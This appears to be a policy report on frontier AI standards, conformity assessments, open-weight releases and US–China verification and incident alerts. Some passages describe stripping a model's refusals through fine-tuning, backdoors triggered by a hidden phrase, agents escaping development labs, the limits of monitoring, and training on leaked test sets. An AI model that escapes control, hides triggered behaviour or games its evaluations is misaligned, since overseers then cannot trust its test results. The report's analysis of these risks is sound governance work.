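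Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. A developer releasing a model every three months would release 13 in the time it takes to produce one standard at the pace of EN 18286, and 20 between ISO's five-yearly reviews of a standard.

Faster standards committees would solve only part of the problem. If experts still disagree about how to run a test, a committee that hurries may lock in the wrong method for years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that new frontier safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) adds that existing AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. In March 2025, the director of the UK institute said that nobody should expect mature standards for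 current uses of AI while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

### When should a change void an assessment?

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes do not count if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This works for a medical scanner whose maker expects to retrain it on new images, but a frontier developer often can't say in advance what its next round of training will enable the model to do.

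The Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. But a few hundred training examples can remove a model's trained refusals, using a tiny fraction of that computing power. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, therefore combine a computing threshold with a search for risks the modification could create or worsen.

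They designed this test to decide who is legally responsible, but assessors could adapt it to decide which results still hold. Many changes affect only some of the results:

| What changes | What becomes doubtful | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Capability scores and safeguard results | Both kinds of test, perhaps after a short screening test |
| The model gets new tools or more computing time per task | Capability scores, although the weights are the same | Capability evaluations |
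| The developer replaces a filter | Safeguard results | Safeguard tests |
| The developer opens an internal model to the public | The judgement that the risk is acceptable | The risk assessment, with the existing scores |
| Outsiders find a better way to elicit abilities or defeat safeguards | Either set of results, although the developer changed nothing | The tests that the discovery affects |

The last row has no good equivalent for kettles, because a model's assessment can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A model's certificate therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that would void it.

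Small changes can also add up, as they did in the Boeing 737 MAX. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment whenever an update raises a model's success rate on hacking tasks by more than 5 percentage points. Five updates that each add 4 points would take the model from 30 to 50 per cent without triggering an assessment. If assessors instead compared each version with the last one they had fully assessed, the second update would trigger one, because the model would have gained 8 points.

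### Shorter documents, movable thresholds and continuous monitoring

Government agencies can publish a short technical document much faster than ISO can publish a standard. In October 2026, months after the first disclosures, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The American testing centre CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, contributed to it. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents, from technical controls and monitoring to shutting an agent down and notifying the government. It carries a version number, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details.

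It also defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security. Other governments could adopt that definition immediately, even if they kept their own reporting deadlines. However, such documents have weak legal status. Three agencies of one government wrote this one, so it would probably not count as an international standard under the WTO's TBT Agreement. Following it would also bring no presumption of compliance in the EU.

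Developers are writing their own guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company would eventually like this documentation to become a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power, but it concedes that being as rigorous will be hard for AI.

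Another remedy is to put only the slow-changing parts of a requirement in the standard. The standard would require developers to test before release, record their elicitation and compare the result with the current threshold. A regulator would publish the threshold and the list of approved tests, and could revise both within weeks. The OECD's chemicals system works similarly. Governments last revised the principles of Good Laboratory Practice in 1997, but they have kept adding and updating guidelines for individual tests. Certificates would have to state which version of the threshold the assessor used, or a regulator abroad could assume that a model that passed under an old threshold also meets the current one.

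Assessors could also stay in place between releases. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's so they can continuously examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. If a developer releases a new model every three months, that would be about one report per model, whereas an annual surveillance audit would miss most of the models.

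Continuous assessment still depends on seeing what a model is doing. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Monitoring also mostly detects what a model does, whereas capability evaluations test what it could do if asked. An embedded evaluator who sees no attempt to design a pathogen learns little about whether the model could help design one. Assessors can use monitoring to decide when to test again, but not as a substitute for testing.

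### Once anyone can download the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can quickly add a filter or switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and share the result. A certifier can withdraw the certificate, and the AI Office can order a recall, but neither step deletes the copies users already have. The British committee calls for stronger safeguards before an open-weight release because it is irreversible.

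Publishing a model does not exempt it from the EU's rules. Making it available can count as placing it on the market even if it is free, and *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* concludes that the exemption for scientific research does not cover publication. Some duties that apply after release are hard to carry out, though. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep monitoring them, as CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) explains. A developer can look for misuse in the traffic on its own servers, but it may learn how someone used a downloaded copy only from the news.

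Governments have little time between when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A safeguard that works only while the developer controls access may therefore protect the public for about half a year, which is much less time than it takes to write a standard.

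A foreign regulator can still learn a good deal from an assessment of the original model. It can compare cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the file changes, to confirm that it has the same file the assessor tested. It can then repeat the tests without the developer's permission, so an open model is the easiest kind to check for a country whose institute has no access agreements.

The capability score also gives the regulator a minimum for what the downloaded model can do. If the original completes 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, anyone who downloads it has a tool that can do at least that well under the same conditions. It may do better, because users can add tools or train the model further. Safeguard results are the least useful to the regulator, since the people it worries about will remove the safeguards first.

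Assessors can make their work more useful by attacking the model as criminals would. Suppose a team spends two days and a stated budget retraining a model, which then completes 45 per cent of the test tasks. A regulator should plan for criminals who have a version at least that capable. If the threshold were 40 per cent, the ordinary test would have supported release, but the test after retraining would have counted against it. The developer has to arrange the second test before it publishes the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

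When a company sells a modified model, that version needs its own assessment. Hacker and Holweg recommend that the original developer test the base model under general conditions, and that whoever adapts it test the new version for its intended use. If both versions remain available, investigators can run the same prompt on each to see which one introduced a fault. Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of general-purpose models and modifications. If its entries included file hashes and test records, a regulator could check whether an unfamiliar model was registered and find the tests to repeat. People who modify a model for criminal purposes would not register it, so the regulator would still have to test unregistered copies itself.

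## Would the United States, the European Union and China accept each other's assessments?

A regulator in any country can download an open-weight model and test it. To assess a closed model, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation or someone else's test results. Most of the leading closed models come from American companies and most of the leading open ones from Chinese companies, so Chinese officials need American assessments more than American officials need Chinese ones.

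Companies usually want mutual recognition so they can sell in each other's markets, as makers of radio equipment did. That reason does not apply between the United States and China for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their services in mainland China. The main purpose there would be to reassure each side that the other's developers are not about to cause a disaster. The EU differs because it is a large market for American models and has the legal power to supervise the companies that make them.

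### What each of them accepts today

None of the three has promised to accept another's finding that a frontier model is safe. What they do accept is more modest:

| | Accepts from abroad | Does not accept | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint tests with other members of the Network, to compare methods | Foreign tests in place of the NSA's classified cyber evaluations; foreign incident rules in place of California's | The NSA keeps its tests secret, and California lets only federal rules replace its own |
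| European Union | Tests by qualified outside evaluators, as part of a developer's evidence; international standards where they cover the Code of Practice | ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of a lawful quality management system; assessors of high-risk systems from countries without an agreement | The Commission found that the standard rests on a different idea of risk, and the AI Act requires an agreement |
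| China | ISO/IEC 42001, which it adopted as a national standard in 2024 | Foreign tests in place of its own security assessment of public generative AI services | The assessment covers political content as well as safety |

China's security assessment comes from its 2023 measures on generative AI, which the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists among the country's efforts to reduce AI risks. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values", which no American or European laboratory tests for. A European regulator, in turn, would learn little from a Chinese approval about whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

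Companies already carry some evidence across borders. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that American developers have worked with the US testing centre CAISI before releasing models, signed the EU's Code of Practice and worked with Britain. A developer could therefore give the AI Office an American or British test report. The Office might find the report persuasive but could still ask for more tests.

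### OpenAI's plan for American-led standards

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called on the United States to lead other countries in writing common technical standards for frontier models. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process, building on AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They would consult independent experts and the developers of open and closed models. Each government would then decide whether to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI stressed that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models".

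The proposal concentrates on recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems taking over more of the work of building their successors. The standards could cover three subjects:

- Measurement: how to track progress towards self-improvement, and how much research AI systems carry out on their own inside a company.
- Human oversight: among other things, which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
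- Incidents: how to classify, track and report them, using common levels of severity.

An OpenAI official told Axios that the incident standards should cover both test environments and real-world use (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). Covering test environments would help with a gap in European law, since the AI Act may not apply to an agent that escapes during development. It would also tell foreign regulators more about development, the stage they now know least about. Developers may resist the measurements, though, because a detailed account of how a company automates its research would be valuable to its rivals.

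According to Constantin, OpenAI's models for the plan are aviation and financial stability, two fields in which governments follow common technical rules but keep the final say. The comparison is partly fair. Bank supervisors wrote the non-binding Basel standards into their own laws, and each aviation authority still issues its own certificates. But the shared standards matter in both industries because national law makes them compulsory. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate, and a bank that falls short of its capital requirement has to answer to a supervisor. OpenAI seems to accept that some law is necessary. Less than two weeks earlier, its *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had called for mandatory national safety requirements. If governments did not enact them, the international standards would be voluntary everywhere.

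The plan is also more likely to appeal to American allies than to China. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the two governments disagree about the role of bodies such as the United Nations. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation with close ties to the Chinese government, wants a framework centred on the UN. OpenAI's list of institutes includes neither a Chinese one nor the EU's AI Office, the body that can legally demand access to models in Europe.

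China might accept the same text if it came from ISO, where Chinese and American experts already work on AI standards together. Going through ISO would take longer but would give the text a better claim to be an international standard under the WTO's TBT Agreement. OpenAI has continued to promote the idea, and on 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which offers a starting point for shared safety standards. The main European move since September is the Paris Declaration, which several European governments signed but the EU, the United States and China did not.

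### The US–China incident channel

While OpenAI was publishing its proposal, the American and Chinese governments were considering something narrower. They had discussed AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the planned talks as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

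On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents that threaten national security, and said he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two sides kept American export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

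Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the channel later that week, along with a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". The White House had said the leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Even this trivial difference suggests how carefully the two sides would need to write a shared definition of an incident.

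Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would not oblige either country to accept the other's results. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

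Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. On 19 November Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

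It makes sense for the United States and China to start with alerts, because an alert is useful even to a government that distrusts the sender. If China warned that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and was attacking a certain kind of server, American officials could look for it on their own networks. A government also has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies. But it has a motive to exaggerate how safe those companies are, so a report from either government that a model had passed its tests would deserve more suspicion.

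However, a lack of alerts on the channel would not prove that no incidents had occurred. Each government can report only what its developers tell it, and it may decide that an incident is too sensitive to mention. The two countries would need to agree on which events require an alert, and how quickly. They could start with the definition of a control incident that three American agencies published in October, although China may be reluctant to adopt a text that the NSA helped to write.

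### Have rivals checked each other before?

Some people argue that rival countries can still cooperate in this way. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began overseeing civilian nuclear energy in 1957 and continued to do so while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more detailed precedent. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the two missiles looked the same from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. American inspectors could therefore tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the closed launch canister, without seeing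 how the Soviets had built the warheads.

This shows that rivals can design a check that reveals one fact and little else. But the inspectors worked under a binding treaty and had a physical quantity to measure. The 2026 paper argues that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Researchers are studying the internal workings of models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

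*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic, concluding that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the 2023 paper is mainly about how developers use large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors can count and examine chips, but they can't measure a model's dangerous abilities as directly.

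### What the United States and China could verify

American, Chinese and European researchers address this problem in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that can be checked. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

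The table illustrates how these approaches might apply to four claims. The examples are not from the paper.

| Claim | How the other country could check it | What secrets it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its safety process before release | Oversight: inspectors read records and interview staff | Business plans, research methods and security weaknesses |
| The institute reported its test results honestly | Proof: the institute commits to its records in advance, then reveals a random sample | The tasks and answers in the sample |
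| The developer declared every training run above an agreed size | Infrastructure: devices in data centres record how the chips are used | The size and timing of training runs |
| The model scores below an agreed danger line | Infrastructure: both countries use a data centre that each has inspected | Only the score, if the system works as designed |

The proof-based check can limit disclosure considerably. If a Chinese institute had tested a model on 200 hacking tasks, it could first send American officials a cryptographic hash of each transcript, so that it could not alter the transcripts later without detection. The officials would then ask to see 30 transcripts chosen at random, confirm that these match their hashes and check the scoring.

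If the institute had scored 20 of the 200 tasks wrongly, the Americans would probably find at least one of the errors by checking 15 per cent of the tasks, since the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 3 per cent. But hashes can't prove that a transcript is genuine. A dishonest institute could invent all 200 transcripts before sending the hashes, or use a weaker model than the one it named.

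A shared data centre would deal with this more directly. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate, mutually verified data centre for computations that keep their inputs private. In principle, China could supply a model and the United States a secret test, and both would receive only the score. Each would have to be confident that the other had not hidden a way to copy its files. A developer whose most valuable asset is its model weights would probably want the system to work for years on less valuable models first.

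Computing power is easier to check than a model's abilities. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier models need it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an estimate that outsiders could detect a facility with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, but acknowledges that the estimate comes from a single analysis. The paper also leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing an agreement at home, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before the technical limits do. Even with a perfect record of computing power, a regulator would know how large a training run was but not whether the resulting model could hack into a power company.

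### Why they might still refuse

The NSA's tests show how security can keep governments from accepting each other's assessments. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that the United States is well placed to shape global AI governance because its government has classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in weapons. These resources could make American tests better but harder to share. The WTO's TBT Agreement would not help, because it lets a government withhold information it considers essential to its security.

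Fear of theft is another obstacle. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) list accusations of AI theft among the sources of mistrust, although experts they consulted saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management. An inspector who checks how a developer protects its weights might also learn how to steal them. Leaked test sets are also a risk, because a developer could train its model to pass them. Other disputes could interrupt the talks too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips are already straining relations after the Shenzhen summit.

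The United States and China may each resist being checked if they believe they can gain a decisive advantage in AI. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. It suggests that mutual warning would appeal to both countries if they expected development to continue and neither thought a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. It acknowledges that a large enough lead might bring a permanent advantage, which would make concealment more tempting.

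Some American politicians distrust Chinese models even when anyone can test them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the news site The Record. The chairs called this use a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

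Such a ban would exclude a model because of its origin, even if an American laboratory had assessed it favourably. The chairs' concern has some technical basis. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase may never trigger the hidden behaviour. But American developers could do this too, so a Chinese regulator could use the same argument to exclude their models.

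If American officials will not rely on their own tests of Chinese models, they are even less likely to rely on tests by a laboratory with links to the Chinese state. But state links do not always prevent acceptance. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accepted security certificates from a body that belonged to Spain's intelligence service. They could assess its work, and most of them regarded Spain as a friendly country. The United States and China are not friendly in this way, so they would need much better ways to check each other's work.

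Accreditation does not fill this gap, because accreditors still have no agreed standard for laboratories that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Chinese and American accreditors already recognise each other's accreditations of ordinary laboratories through Global ACI. This shows that the two countries' technical bodies can cooperate despite political tension, but it is little evidence that they would accept each other's assessments of frontier models.

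International comparisons need careful reading for the same reason. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August to assess how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks, including their standards, evaluation, compliance and international cooperation. Membership of an accreditation network is easy to find in public records, so an index can give credit for it much more easily than it can measure how good a country's testers are.

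The index is more useful for showing what is missing. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (seven at most) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most countries were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or verification. The authors warn against treating the results as a ranking. A Beijing institute led the writing, but the contributors included the British Standards Institution and the French nonprofit SaferAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the project's three leaders, also worked on the US–China verification paper. Researchers in different countries can evidently agree on the problems before their governments accept each other's results.

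### A club of allies or an agreement with China?

Like-minded countries could build a system among themselves. They could share sensitive test records under existing security agreements, observe each other's evaluations and exclude a member that stopped cooperating. European governments did something similar for security evaluations of smart cards. OpenAI is also backing the Appia initiative, which it says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* will develop a common technical language so that institutions can trust each other's work. A small group could probably agree on such a language sooner than the whole world.

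It is less clear who would belong to the club. Trump opposes global rules, and the EU has its own binding law. Allies can still disagree about how strictly to regulate a profitable industry, as the failed parts of the 1998 EU–US agreement showed.

A club without China would also have little influence over some of the most widely used open-weight models. The House chairs complained that American companies were adopting these models in large numbers. If Chinese developers ignored the club's standard, it would not improve their safety tests before release, and no member could recall the weights afterwards. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If that body and the club wrote rival standards, countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America might have to choose between them, and developers might have to pay for two sets of tests.

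An agreement that includes China would have to be limited. It could cover alerts, incident severity levels and a common format for evaluation records, but probably not access to unreleased models or tests for weapons capabilities. It might also give both governments credit for cooperating while little changed inside their companies. Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments, for example, but the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed no safety framework from the company. Some Western signatories also did badly, so the problem may be unenforced promises more than China's participation.

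Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes an even less demanding approach in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls it "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic. If each country improved safety at home for its own reasons, neither would have to trust the other before starting or reveal its secrets, but each would have less assurance about what the other was doing.

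Governments could pursue more than one of these options. The Common Criteria members kept a broad agreement on simple evaluations while some of them went further in a smaller group, and governments could do the same for AI. The main danger is that the smaller group would take up all the available experts and leave the agreement with China as an unused contact channel.

The two countries could reduce that danger with a joint test that puts few secrets at risk. Each government's testers would run the same public tasks on one American and one Chinese open-weight model, then exchange full transcripts. The weights and tasks would already be public, so neither country would have to reveal a closed model or a secret test set. If their scores differed by 30 points, as South Korea's and Singapore's once did, they would find out before they had to decide whether to believe an alert.
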